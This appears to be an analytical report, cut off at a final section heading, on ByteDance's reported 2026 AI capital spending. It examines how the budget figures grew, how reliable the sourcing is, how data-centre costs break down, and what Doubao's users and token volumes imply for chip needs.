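# ByteDance's 160 billion yuan AI capital budget for 2026

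## ByteDance and what an AI capital budget pays for

ByteDance is a private internet company based in Beijing. It is known abroad for TikTok and in China for Douyin, the Chinese version of the same short-video app. Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded it in 2012, and its first big product was Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company planned 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) of capital spending for 2026, more than half of it on AI chips. SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) relays the main figures. How much computing power that sum represents depends a good deal on what counts as capital spending and on what else ByteDance does with its chips.

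### The company

ByteDance has no listed shares and publishes no group accounts, so almost every figure for its finances comes from unnamed people talking to reporters, and the figures don't always agree. Revenue for 2025 was $186 billion according to 凤凰网's *TikTok欧洲和拉美营收91亿美元，首次盈利* (2026), a Chinese portal's digest of a Forbes story, and about $200 billion according to 虎嗅网's *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* (2026), a business column. For the first half of 2026, The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reports a net profit of $20 billion and revenue growth of around 30%, citing three people with knowledge of the results. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026), which draws on the same story, gives revenue for the period as $120 billion.

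Douyin still brings in most of ByteDance's revenue. The Chinese business relies on advertising, e-commerce and local services, such as restaurant deals and hotel bookings. The overseas share, which comes mainly from TikTok, rose from about 25% of revenue in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and went above 30% in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). That would put overseas revenue above $36 billion for the six months. The British company that runs TikTok in the UK, Europe and Latin America files public accounts, which show revenue of $9.1 billion in 2025, up 45.7%, and its first profit.

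The AI side brings in much less income. Doubao is both ByteDance's chatbot app, launched in August 2023, and the family of models it sells to businesses. A research division called Seed, which dates from 2023, trains the models. Volcano Engine, the cloud arm, charges customers for access to them and rents out computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao*, put ByteDance's AI income at about $4 billion a year in July 2026, when the company was also moving its office app, Lark, into Doubao and the cloud unit. That is roughly 2% of the group's revenue, so for now ByteDance pays for its chips with income from videos, adverts and shopping.

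ByteDance gave up control of part of TikTok's American business but kept another part. A 2024 US law required ByteDance to sell the business or face a ban. The deadline passed in January 2025, the app briefly went offline, and President Trump then extended the deadline while he looked for a deal. The deal he announced that September valued the business at roughly $14 billion, according to Vice President JD Vance. Fortune (2026) considered that surprisingly low for a business with such a large audience.

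The new joint venture was formed in January 2026. ByteDance holds 19.9% of it, while the software company Oracle, the private-equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX hold 15% each, according to the official announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. The venture handles American users' data, content moderation and the recommendation algorithm. Advertising, e-commerce and marketing stay with TikTok's other US entities, which ByteDance still owns outright, according to Yicai Global's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake*. That may be why the deal involved so little money. In August 2026 the White House ended its ban on TikTok on federal government devices, citing the new ownership, according to PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership*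 (2026).

### Buying computing power and renting it

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last for years, such as servers, chips, buildings and power equipment. Operating costs are the ongoing expenses of running the business, such as salaries, electricity and rented computing.

The research group Epoch AI has modelled the cost of building and running an American data centre with one gigawatt of servers. (A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) It estimates that the site costs close to $38 billion to build. Running it costs about $0.9 billion a year, including $594 million for electricity, $143 million for taxes, $120 million for maintenance and $40 million for staff, according to the summary in 金融界's *图解｜建造并运营一座数据中心有多“烧钱”？* (2026). The electricity figure is consistent with Epoch AI's published assumptions. Servers that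 run at 71% of capacity on average, plus 14% for cooling and other overheads, use about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $590 million at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

So most of the cost of an AI data centre comes at the start, and the owner's capex shows it. A tenant's capex shows almost none of it. Suppose ByteDance rents that same gigawatt from an owner in Southeast Asia. The owner books the $38 billion, ByteDance pays rent, and the rent goes into ByteDance's operating costs year by year. (Accounting rules treat some long leases more like purchases, so the line isn't perfectly clean.)

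American companies do this too. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) describes how leases and joint ventures increasingly separate the users of computing from the owners of the assets. But ByteDance has an extra reason to rent, because US rules keep the best chips out of China while data centres abroad can have them. According to the Financial Times story, ByteDance was expected to lease more data centres overseas as a backup plan. In November 2026 it was also close to a $500 million deal for Microsoft servers (Bangura, 2026, *TikTok owner nears $500 million deal for Microsoft servers*). If the deal is a rental, the payments will probably never appear in a capital budget. A company that leases servers abroad may therefore use far more computing power than its capex suggests.

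There is a smaller distortion in the other direction. Volcano Engine buys machines to rent to other businesses, so some of ByteDance's capex pays for computing that its customers use.

A company depreciates an asset by deducting part of its cost from profit each year of its useful life. Servers that cost 10 billion yuan and last five years reduce profit by 2 billion yuan a year, even though the company paid for them upfront.

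The annual cost depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. Goldman Sachs gives AI chips a useful life of four to six years, both because they wear out and because each new generation makes the old one uneconomic. Buildings get about 20 years and power equipment often 25 or more. In Epoch AI's model, the gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs and the cost of capital. That rises to about $13 billion if the chips and network gear last only three years, and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven. A budget spent mostly on chips therefore reduces profits sooner and more sharply than the same amount spent on buildings would.

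### What the money buys

Van Nieuwerburgh prices a typical 200-megawatt AI campus in the United States at $8.2 billion. Computing equipment takes $5.6 billion of that (68%), the data centre facility $2.2 billion (27%) and extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion (5%). Such a campus holds about 1,170 racks, each a cabinet with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips inside, and at about $4 million apiece the racks alone come to $4.7 billion, more than half of everything. The main things on the shopping list are these:

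- AI chips, the processors that do the arithmetic of AI models.
- Memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. A slow supply of data leaves an expensive chip idle.
- Networking, the cables and switches that let thousands of chips work on one job.
- Buildings and land. Land is a trivial part of the bill in Epoch AI's model.
- Power equipment: substations, transformers, generators, and batteries for when the grid fails.
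- Cooling, which increasingly means piping liquid right up to the chips.

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives a finer breakdown of the total by the brokerage Bernstein. Mechanical and electrical systems take close to a third of the money, with generators and turbines at about 6%, transformers at 5% and backup power supplies at 4%. Cooling takes about 4% of total spending and storage 1–1.5%. Memory makers receive roughly 3–4%, or $1–1.2 billion per gigawatt. These shares date from when Nvidia's GB200 was the standard system, and they change with component prices.

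Estimates of the cost of a whole gigawatt vary. Bernstein's from October 2026 run from $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion depending on the chip, according to 财联社's *海外研选* (2026), and Van Nieuwerburgh's is about $41 billion. The estimates differ partly because people define a gigawatt differently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, because cooling and other overheads use some of the power the site draws.

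At $38 billion a gigawatt, ByteDance's $23 billion would pay for about 0.6 gigawatts. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate uses American prices and assumes Nvidia systems that ByteDance may not import into China.

### What the chips do

ByteDance needs AI chips for training and inference. In training, the chips process enormous amounts of text, images or video and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. According to the Financial Times story, ByteDance's new processors are for both.

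Training includes experiments, failed attempts and models that are never released, as well as the final run that produces the finished model. Epoch AI estimates that the final run accounted for less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. That run can still be large. The one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Inference costs, by contrast, rise with use. If an assistant's traffic doubles, it needs roughly twice the computing, unless engineers reduce the amount required for each answer.

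Companies usually measure that traffic in tokens, the units of text, image or sound that a model reads or writes. In text, a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Companies such as ByteDance publish daily token counts, which are a fair guide to how much people use a service. They are a rougher guide to the number of chips behind it, because a large model needs more computation per token than a small one.

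ByteDance can use all this for recommendations and advertising as well as chatbots. When someone swipes to the next video on Douyin, a model has already estimated, for a batch of candidates, how likely that person is to watch to the end, leave a like or buy something, and the app shows whatever scores well. Similar predictions about clicks or purchases help decide which advert appears. Like chatbots, these systems use trained models. The TikTok joint venture, for instance, is responsible for retraining the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Recommendation and advertising models rely on the same sort of arithmetic as chatbots and can run on the same kinds of chips.

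The columnist in 虎嗅网 argues that ByteDance's real business is allocating attention by algorithm, and reports that its apps take 40% of the time people in China spend on the 50 biggest apps, compared with 29% for its rival Tencent's. ByteDance would need a great many AI chips even without its chatbot, Doubao. It publishes no split between recommendation, advertising and chatbots, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its "AI spending" goes on the kind of AI that competes with OpenAI, but counting all of it certainly overstates the amount.

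### Two governments and two currencies

The American and Chinese governments both restrict how ByteDance can spend its budget. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China. It bars Nvidia's Blackwell generation and allows the older H200 only under licence. Beijing presses Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, to protect a young domestic industry. When the budget story appeared in December 2025, Trump had just said he would ease the controls on the H200, and China's government had not yet allowed any Chinese company to buy it, according to SiliconANGLE. These restrictions are a big change for Chinese companies, which have traditionally spent 50 to 75% of their capex on foreign chips, according to Goldman Sachs' *China’s AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025). The balance was already shifting towards domestic producers.

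Reports about ByteDance also switch between yuan and dollars, and the yuan strengthened from about 7.0 to the dollar in December 2025 to about 6.7 in September 2026. At those rates, 160 billion yuan is $22.9 billion and $23.9 billion respectively, so the exchange rate alone can account for $1 billion of apparent growth. Conversions in this report use whichever of the two rates is nearer in time, except where an outlet made its own conversion (SiliconANGLE's $23.1 billion implies a rate of about 6.9).

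## How the reported budget grew during 2026

The Financial Times first reported the 160 billion yuan budget on 23 December 2025, citing two unnamed people. ByteDance announced nothing. By the end of May 2026, other news organisations were reporting sums up to three times as large. These later figures don't all measure the same thing, so the apparent growth depends a lot on which ones a reader compares.

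### The December 2025 plan

According to Zhang and Xing's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*, two people said ByteDance had a preliminary plan for 160 billion yuan of capital expenditure in 2026, about 7% more than the roughly 150 billion yuan for AI infrastructure in 2025. ByteDance's revenue grew by 29% in 2025, according to IT之家's *因AI投入加大，消息称字节跳动今年上半年利润降至200亿美元* (2026), a Chinese digest of a story in The Information. If revenue kept growing at that pace, the company would have spent a smaller share of it on capital expenditure under this first plan than it had the year before.

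AI processors accounted for 85 billion yuan of the plan, or 53%. The other 75 billion presumably covers buildings, power equipment, networking and the rest of the servers. ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Reuters ran a short item on the story but could not immediately verify it (Shah, 2025, *ByteDance plans to spend $23 billion towards AI infrastructure in 2026*).

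ByteDance wanted to buy about 20,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips as a test order, at around $20,000 each, according to a single person cited in Invezz's *TikTok owner plans $23B investment in AI capex* (2025). The order would cost $400 million, or 2.8 billion yuan, about 3% of the processor budget. But if ByteDance could buy H200s without restriction, it might raise its 2026 spending sharply, according to TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly to Boost 2026 AI Spend to $23B*. Reuters separately reported a plan to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips if the sales went ahead, more than the whole processor budget, according to GMT8 Press' *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan*.

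The 160 billion yuan was what ByteDance expected to spend if Nvidia's chips stayed hard to get, not a limit on its spending. The figure also excluded the billions of dollars ByteDance spends on leasing data centres abroad.

### What ByteDance had spent before

How fast the budget is growing depends on the starting point, and the figures for earlier years are shaky too.

The usual figure for ByteDance's capital spending in 2024 is 80 billion yuan. It comes from analysts at Zheshang Securities, a Chinese brokerage, who also forecast that spending would double to 160 billion yuan in 2025, with 90 billion for computing power and the rest for infrastructure such as data centres. Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom* covered their research at the end of 2024. The Financial Times later reported the same sum for 2026, so the two figures are easy to confuse. If the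 analysts had been right about 2025, the December plan would have meant no growth.

Two news stories also gave figures for 2025 before or just after the year began, and ByteDance disputed both.

The Information reported in December 2024 that ByteDance expected to invest over $20 billion in AI chips, data centres and hardware such as submarine cables during 2025, including up to $7 billion on Nvidia chips. A spokesperson called the claims about Nvidia purchases inaccurate, according to TechNode (2024). The denial did not address the $20 billion total.

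Three weeks later the Financial Times reported that ByteDance had budgeted more than $12 billion for AI infrastructure in 2025, with about 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion) for AI chips in China and $6.8 billion for training models abroad on Nvidia hardware. This time ByteDance rejected the whole story. Inside Telecom's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Plans to Spend $12 bln on AI Chips* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "The anonymously sourced information about our plan is incorrect." Lv's *ByteDance Denies TikTok Owner Plans to Invest USD12 Billion in AI Infrastructure* reports that a representative also told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the company took AI investment seriously but that the reported budget plans were wrong.

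ByteDance did not supply a corrected figure with either denial, so it may have objected because the number was too high, because it was too low, or because the details were wrong. Eleven months later, the Financial Times put 2025 spending at about 150 billion yuan ($21 billion), well above its own January figure and very close to The Information's. The two Financial Times figures don't strictly contradict each other, since the January story concentrated on chips and training capacity and may have covered a narrower set of purchases. Still, it would have been badly wrong to infer from the denial that ByteDance planned to spend less than $12 billion.

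In May 2026, Rallies' *ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft*, a machine-written summary apparently based on a Bloomberg story, gave a third figure for 2025 capital spending, $25 billion. At 7.0 yuan to the dollar, that is 175 billion yuan, 25 billion yuan more than the Financial Times figure. The difference is more than twice the increase in the December plan. If ByteDance spent 175 billion yuan in 2025, a budget of 160 billion for 2026 would have been a cut of about 9%.

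The $25 billion might include offices, warehouses and ordinary servers that the Financial Times left out when it counted only AI infrastructure. That would reconcile the figures, but none of the reports confirms it. The "7% rise" is too uncertain to support much of an argument. The increase from 2024 is much more reliable, because 150 and 175 billion yuan are both roughly double the 2024 figure of 80 billion.

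### The revisions of May 2026

The South China Morning Post reported the first increase on 9 May. In *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, Feng (2026) wrote that ByteDance had raised its planned capital expenditure for the year to more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion). Two people familiar with the matter said this was at least 25% above the preliminary plan of 160 billion yuan. One of them attributed the increase to the company's growing commitment to AI and the rising cost of memory chips. ByteDance was also spending a larger share of the budget on Chinese chips.

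The increase had little to do with the freer chip access that sources had mentioned as a condition in the December plan. Washington had approved H200 exports by then, but Beijing had not yet allowed Chinese companies to import the chips.

TechNode (2026) reported two days later that the new total was 200 billion yuan and the increase 25%, omitting the earlier "more than" and "at least". It converted the total to $28 billion, while the South China Morning Post gave $30 billion. The difference comes entirely from the exchange rate, since both used the same yuan figure. Comparing the Financial Times's $23 billion with the South China Morning Post's $30 billion gives growth of 30%, but the growth in yuan was 25%.

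The second revision came less than three weeks later. On 27 May, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) cited people who said the company was discussing spending as much as $70 billion that year. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, that is about 470 billion yuan, almost three times the first plan and more than double the second. Unlike the two earlier plans, this figure was the upper limit of a sum still under discussion, so the report would also be consistent with a final budget of $45 billion.

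Bloomberg also wrote that the spending would be more than double the previous year's. $70 billion would be more than triple the 150 billion yuan that the Financial Times reported for 2025, and 2.8 times even a 2025 figure of $25 billion. Bloomberg may have been cautious, or its sources may have been working from a higher figure for 2025 than anyone has published.

If ByteDance spent evenly at the 200 billion yuan annual rate from January to May, or about 17 billion a month, it would need to spend 55 billion a month for the rest of the year to reach 470 billion, more than three times the earlier pace. This is only a rough check, because large equipment orders don't arrive evenly. But servers need chips and a site with power, and a company can't triple its purchases of all three just by approving a larger budget. The $70 billion may also include orders that ByteDance places in 2026 and pays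 for later, which would make the total easier to reach.

In August, Bloomberg still described the upper figure of $70 billion as under consideration, according to *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026), an article by the Chinese tech outlet 鞭牛士 that relays Bloomberg's reporting on a large ByteDance loan. The company had also discussed raising its capital spending to $100 billion, or about 670 billion yuan, in 2027 if the economy and the business environment stayed good. That is the least firm number in the series, because it is a possible increase on a sum that ByteDance had not yet settled. Rallies adds that the company reviews its preliminary figures every quarter.

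The $70 billion figure appeared again in November 2026, when people describing a recent staff meeting held by co-founder Zhang Yiming said that a plan to invest up to that amount was at the core of ByteDance's AI strategy, according to 观点网's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026). This wording is firmer than "discussing", but the amount is still "up to" $70 billion, and the report gives no year for the spending.

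No figure for what ByteDance has actually spent in 2026 seems to have come out by early December. The table puts the main figures into yuan, at 7.0 to the dollar for spending in 2025 and 6.7 for later years. (The yuan was still at about 6.7 in late November, judging by a conversion in Stan (2026), in *China’s AI financing gap*.)

| Year | Who reported it | Figure as reported | Billion yuan | What kind of figure |
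|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Zheshang Securities, via Silicon UK | 80 billion yuan | 80 | Analysts' estimate |
| 2025 | Financial Times, via Zhang and Xing | About 150 billion yuan | 150 | Spending, from unnamed sources |
| 2025 | Rallies | $25 billion | 175 | Spending, second-hand |
| 2026 | Financial Times, via Zhang and Xing | 160 billion yuan | 160 | Preliminary plan |
| 2026 | Feng | More than 200 billion yuan | Over 200 | Raised plan |
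| 2026 | Bloomberg | Up to $70 billion | Up to 469 | Upper limit under discussion |
| 2027 | Bloomberg, via 鞭牛士 | $100 billion | 670 | Possibility, if conditions stay good |

It makes the most sense to compare 160 billion yuan with "more than 200 billion" yuan, because both are plans for the same year and the same two people gave both numbers. It is much less informative to compare what ByteDance spent in 2025 with the $70 billion, which is the most it might spend.

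### How dearer memory raises a budget

A larger budget doesn't always buy more computing power. If the price of a component rises, a company has to spend more to get the same number of servers. Higher memory prices can raise an AI budget in two ways. Ordinary servers contain memory modules, which the buyer pays for fairly directly. AI chips also come with stacks of very fast memory in the same package, so ByteDance pays more for the chips if that memory's price rises and the chipmaker passes on the increase.

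The percentage increase in the total cost equals memory's share of the cost multiplied by the percentage increase in the price of memory. For example, if memory makes up 200,000 yuan, or 20%, of the cost of a 1 million yuan server and then doubles in price, the same server costs 1.2 million yuan, which is 20% more for no gain in speed.

The May increase, from 160 to 200 billion yuan, was 40 billion yuan, or 25%. The source who mentioned memory did not say how much of this came from higher prices and how much from more equipment, so outsiders can only estimate the effect of memory prices by making assumptions.

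Applying the 20% to the whole budget would overstate the effect, because buildings and transformers contain hardly any memory. In the typical American AI campus that Van Nieuwerburgh describes, computing equipment is 68% of the cost, so if memory is 20% of the equipment cost, it is 13.6% of the total. Bernstein's figure of 3–4% for memory makers is much lower. The next table shows the effect on a budget of 160 billion yuan in each case.

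| Memory's share of the whole budget | Budget if memory doubles in price | Part of the 40 billion yuan explained | Price rise needed to explain all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (middle of Bernstein's range) | 165.6 billion yuan | 14% | About 710% |
| 13.6% (20% of computing equipment) | 181.8 billion yuan | 54% | About 180% |
| 20% (20% of everything) | 192 billion yuan | 80% | 125% |

In the middle case, a doubling of memory prices would account for a little over half of the increase, and ByteDance could still buy about 10% more equipment than it had planned in December. Memory prices would have to nearly triple from the level assumed in the December plan to account for the whole increase. The 160 billion yuan presumably already included any price rise before December.

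Bernstein's estimate of memory's share of the cost is probably too low for ByteDance. The company buys more Chinese chips, and its video apps need many ordinary servers, where memory makes up more of the cost than in a rack of expensive Nvidia processors. The share also rises as memory prices rise. However, the South China Morning Post reported a budget of "more than" 200 billion yuan, and any amount above 200 billion adds to the increase that memory prices would have to account for.

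Memory prices probably account for a substantial part of the May increase, though not all of it, which fits what the source said. They can't explain a budget of $70 billion (469 billion yuan). Even if memory made up a fifth of the 160 billion yuan budget, it would have to cost almost eleven times as much for price alone to account for the difference. If ByteDance spends anything near $70 billion, it will be buying far more equipment.

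### How good the sourcing is

All of the figures for 2026 come from people whom reporters describe as familiar with the matter. Readers can't tell whether such a person is a finance manager who has seen the budget or an investor or supplier who heard the number at a meeting. This matters because a supplier may know how many chips ByteDance has asked about without knowing what its board approved.

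The 160 billion yuan figure has the best support. Two sources gave it to the Financial Times in December, and in May two sources told the South China Morning Post that it had been ByteDance's plan before the company raised it. The May report looks like at least partial confirmation because its sources had their own knowledge of the later plan, though they could be the same two people or could have read the earlier figure in the Financial Times. The figure of more than 200 billion yuan comes from two people who spoke to one newspaper. The $70 billion figure comes from Bloomberg's sources and from whoever described Zhang's staff meeting, but those describing the meeting may have repeated a number that had been public for months.

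Most of the articles retell one of the original stories, so their number doesn't show how reliable the figures are. Some also introduce mistakes. SiliconANGLE wrote that ByteDance had "revealed" its plans, although the company had revealed nothing. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, attributed the 85 billion yuan for processors to the company itself, as if ByteDance had published part of its budget. It also mistakenly called the processors CPUs, which are the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers.

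Sources can also have their own reasons for talking. In December 2025 the American and Chinese governments were both deciding how freely H200s could be sold in China, and a story that ByteDance would spend far more if it could buy them was useful to anyone who wanted looser rules. The story may still be true, but the claim about extra spending deserves more caution than the budget figure itself.

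ByteDance denied reports about its 2025 budget but did not respond to the Financial Times about the 2026 one. Its silence does little to confirm the reported figure, because companies stay silent for many reasons and the January 2025 denial turned out to be a poor guide to how much ByteDance would spend.

Such sources can disagree about ByteDance's profit by billions of dollars even after the year is over. Bloomberg's sources put the 2025 figure at roughly $50 billion, while The Information's put it at $42 billion, according to IT之家. In April 2026, Yicai reported that profit had fallen by more than 70%. Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin, publicly disputed that report and said the operating margin had slipped only slightly in the second half of 2025, as 丁 (2026) recounts in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. Some of the gap probably comes from different definitions of profit, since Li excluded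 changes in the cost of preference shares and options. Capital spending figures for 2026 have the same problem with definitions, and the year isn't over yet.

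## Doubao's users and the computing power they need

The Doubao chatbot has grown fast, but it accounts for only some of the computing that ByteDance's models do, and it earns almost nothing. Press reports nonetheless often explain ByteDance's spending by the chatbot's popularity. In December 2025, KrASIA's *ByteDance plans RMB 160 billion AI push* linked the company's expansion into overseas data centres to surging use of the app.

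### The number of users

Doubao is usually said to have had about 159 million monthly users in late 2025. QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that measures app use, counted 345 million in March 2026, nearly twice as many as Alibaba's Qwen in second place, according to 虎嗅网's *字节开始跟你算账了* (2026). By June Doubao had 382 million, up 172% in a year, according to 钛媒体's *豆包收费背后* (2026). That growth implies about 140 million users in June 2025, so the late-2025 figure fits QuestMobile's series reasonably well.

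Doubao apparently lost users for the first time between those two counts. Another Chinese tracking firm, AI Product Ranking, reported that its users fell 1.8% to 330 million in May, after news that ByteDance would charge for some features, according to Yicai's *豆包将推付费版，第三方称上月月活首次下滑* (2026). QuestMobile's June figure is 52 million higher, but the two can't be compared directly because the firms count very differently. For example, AI Product Ranking gave Qwen 234 million users in May, while QuestMobile gave it 167 million in June.

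The newest count, from QuestMobile, puts Doubao at 419 million users in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *红果免费短剧用户量达4.3亿* (2026). It includes people who reach Doubao through mini-programs, small apps that run inside another app such as WeChat. The June figure seems to cover only the Doubao app, so real growth over the summer was probably below 10%. By September, Hongguo, ByteDance's free short-drama app, had overtaken Doubao with 430 million users.

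The average user also used Doubao less, opening it 72 times in September and spending 132.5 minutes in it, down 6.1% and 7.8% from June, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位* (2026). If the number of users rose by 10% and time per user fell by 8%, total time in the app grew by only about 1% in those three months. Chatting on Doubao probably wasn't adding much to ByteDance's need for chips by the autumn.

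Office work may be adding more. ByteDance launched Doubao Work, an assistant that carries out office tasks, on 25 August, and it had passed 8 million daily users by 18 November, according to a company announcement reported in *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* (吕, 2026). QuestMobile put its monthly users at 19.3 million in October, behind Alibaba's office assistant at 46.7 million and Tencent's WorkBuddy at 36.7 million, according to *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (界面新闻, 2026).

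### What the token totals include

Volcano Engine announces the daily token totals, usually at its own events. They rose from 120 billion in May 2024 to more than 180 trillion in June 2026, a 1,500-fold increase (李, 2026, *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro*). No newer total seems to have come out by early December.

| Date | Monthly users | Who counted the users | Tokens a day, from Volcano Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
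| May 2024 | – | – | 120 billion |
| June 2025 | About 140 million | Worked back from QuestMobile's growth rate | About 18 trillion at most, worked back from its growth rate |
| Late 2025 | About 159 million | Unclear | Over 50 trillion |
| March 2026 | 345 million | QuestMobile | Over 120 trillion |
| May 2026 | 330 million | AI Product Ranking | – |
| June 2026 | 382 million | QuestMobile | Over 180 trillion |
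| September 2026 | 419 million, with mini-programs | QuestMobile | – |

Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, said in June that growth showed no sign of slowing, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). ByteDance added roughly 20 trillion daily tokens a month both before and after March, but its percentage growth slowed a lot. The daily total multiplied by 2.4 in a little over three months, then by 1.5 in a little under three.

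The totals cover use of the whole Doubao family of models in the chatbot, in other ByteDance products such as its programming tool TRAE, and by businesses that buy access through Volcano Engine, including car and phone makers. Some articles attribute the entire 180 trillion to the chatbot, which makes it look far more expensive to run than it is.

ByteDance doesn't publish how Doubao's token use divides between its own products and business customers, but 2025 figures allow a rough estimate. Customers of China's public clouds used 1,944 trillion large-model tokens that year, counting both input and output, and Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of them, according to 证券时报. Volcano Engine's share comes to about 2.6 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 15% of Doubao's daily total in mid-2025, so ByteDance's own products probably generated most of the tokens that year. The business share may well have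 risen since, because the number of companies using more than a trillion tokens a year doubled to 200 in the first half of 2026.

National totals don't reliably show Doubao's share of token use. China used 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026), and over 500 trillion in June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). On these figures, Doubao's share would have dropped from 86% to 36% in three months while its own traffic grew by half. More likely, the national statisticians changed what they counted, or never counted the same things as Volcano Engine.

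### Why tokens grow faster than users

In the year to June 2026, the number of Doubao users multiplied by 2.7, while the number of tokens its models processed multiplied by more than ten. Business customers account for some of the difference, but people also give the models much more demanding tasks.

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Chips have to generate every token of those steps, even if the user sees only a short reply.

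Agents are models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a spreadsheet. They increase token use even faster because they keep rereading their earlier work. An agent might start with 5,000 tokens of instructions and documents and add 1,000 tokens of results at each step. If it rereads everything each time, it processes 290,000 tokens in 20 steps, nearly 60 times as many as a model that reads the documents once and answers. At the June event, Tan showed more than 500 agents building a virtual city together, with over a thousand rounds of tool calls. In another demonstration, the new Doubao 2.1 Pro model worked on a chip-design test for almost 18 hours.

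Text chat costs ByteDance a few hundredths of a yuan per user per day, while reasoning, image recognition, and voice and video calls cost several times to tens of times more, according to 高 and 陈's (2026) investigation for the Chinese business outlet LatePost, *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%*.

ByteDance also has a video generator, Seedance. Version 2.0 came out in February 2026, and production companies now use it to make short dramas from scripts and character designs. Tan told reporters that people used to generate videos mostly at weekends, for fun, but that weekday use is now far higher (界面新闻, *对话火山引擎谭待*, 2026). Version 2.5, which ByteDance announced for July, makes clips of up to 30 seconds.

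Seedance puts less pressure on the scarcest chips than its traffic suggests. A language model writes one token at a time and uses all the preceding text at each step, so it needs very fast memory and fast links between chips. Seedance processes a large batch of data at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but cheaper chips, including many Chinese ones, can do it. Tan even said that Seedance doesn't compete with the coding and agent models for computing power at all. That is probably true of running the model, but LatePost notes that training a video model still takes scarce Nvidia or Google chips.

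### From tokens to chips

Outsiders don't know how many chips serve Doubao, but a rough calculation illustrates the scale. Every input except the token total is an assumption.

A model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Many large models use only some of them for any one token, and engineers call those the active parameters. Each one takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so:

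computation per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Fifty trillion tokens a day is about 580 million a second. A model with 30 billion active parameters needs 60 billion operations per token, so the total is about 35 billion billion operations a second. If an H200-class chip delivers 300 trillion useful operations a second, about 30% of the H200's theoretical peak for 16-bit numbers, ByteDance needs about 116,000 such chips. At 180 trillion tokens a day, it needs about 417,000.

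The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Chips at 50 trillion tokens a day | Chips at 180 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116,000 | 417,000 |
| 10 billion active parameters | 39,000 | 139,000 |
| 100 billion active parameters | 386,000 | 1.39 million |
| 100 trillion useful operations a second per chip | 347,000 | 1.25 million |
| Half the tokens reuse earlier computation, at a fifth of the cost | 69,000 | 250,000 |
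| Traffic in the busiest hour is twice the average | 231,000 | 833,000 |

Model size is hard to guess because ByteDance runs several sizes at once. Free users of the chatbot get the lighter Doubao 2.1 Turbo and subscribers get 2.1 Pro, according to 凤凰网财经's *一年6000块的豆包，凭什么让用户掏钱？* (2026).

How much of its computing power a chip puts to useful work depends on the task. A chip can read a long document efficiently because it processes many tokens together. When the model writes its answer one token at a time, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so 100 trillion useful operations is quite plausible for a service that generates a lot of text.

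When an agent rereads a document, the system can reduce the computing power needed by reusing intermediate results from the first reading. Volcano Engine charges 6 yuan per million input tokens for Doubao 2.1 Pro, but only 1.2 yuan when it can reuse stored results. The one-fifth in the table comes from those prices, but ByteDance's actual saving may be larger or smaller.

A company also has to own or rent enough chips for the busiest hour, and many of them are used less at night. Doubao Work gives discounts at set times of day and charges fewer credits for lighter models, according to *豆包工作接入更多模型 并推出限时额度优惠* (每日经济新闻, 2026). Both policies would make sense for a company short of chips at peak times.

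Processing 180 trillion tokens would take more than 8 million chips if the model had 100 billion active parameters, utilisation was poor, demand peaked sharply and no computation was reused. At the $20,000 per H200 reported in December 2025, those chips would cost over $160 billion, several times everything ByteDance has reportedly spent, so smaller models must handle much of the traffic. The formula also fits video poorly, because a generator like Seedance can compute each token dozens of times as it refines a clip.

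### Whether the use earns money

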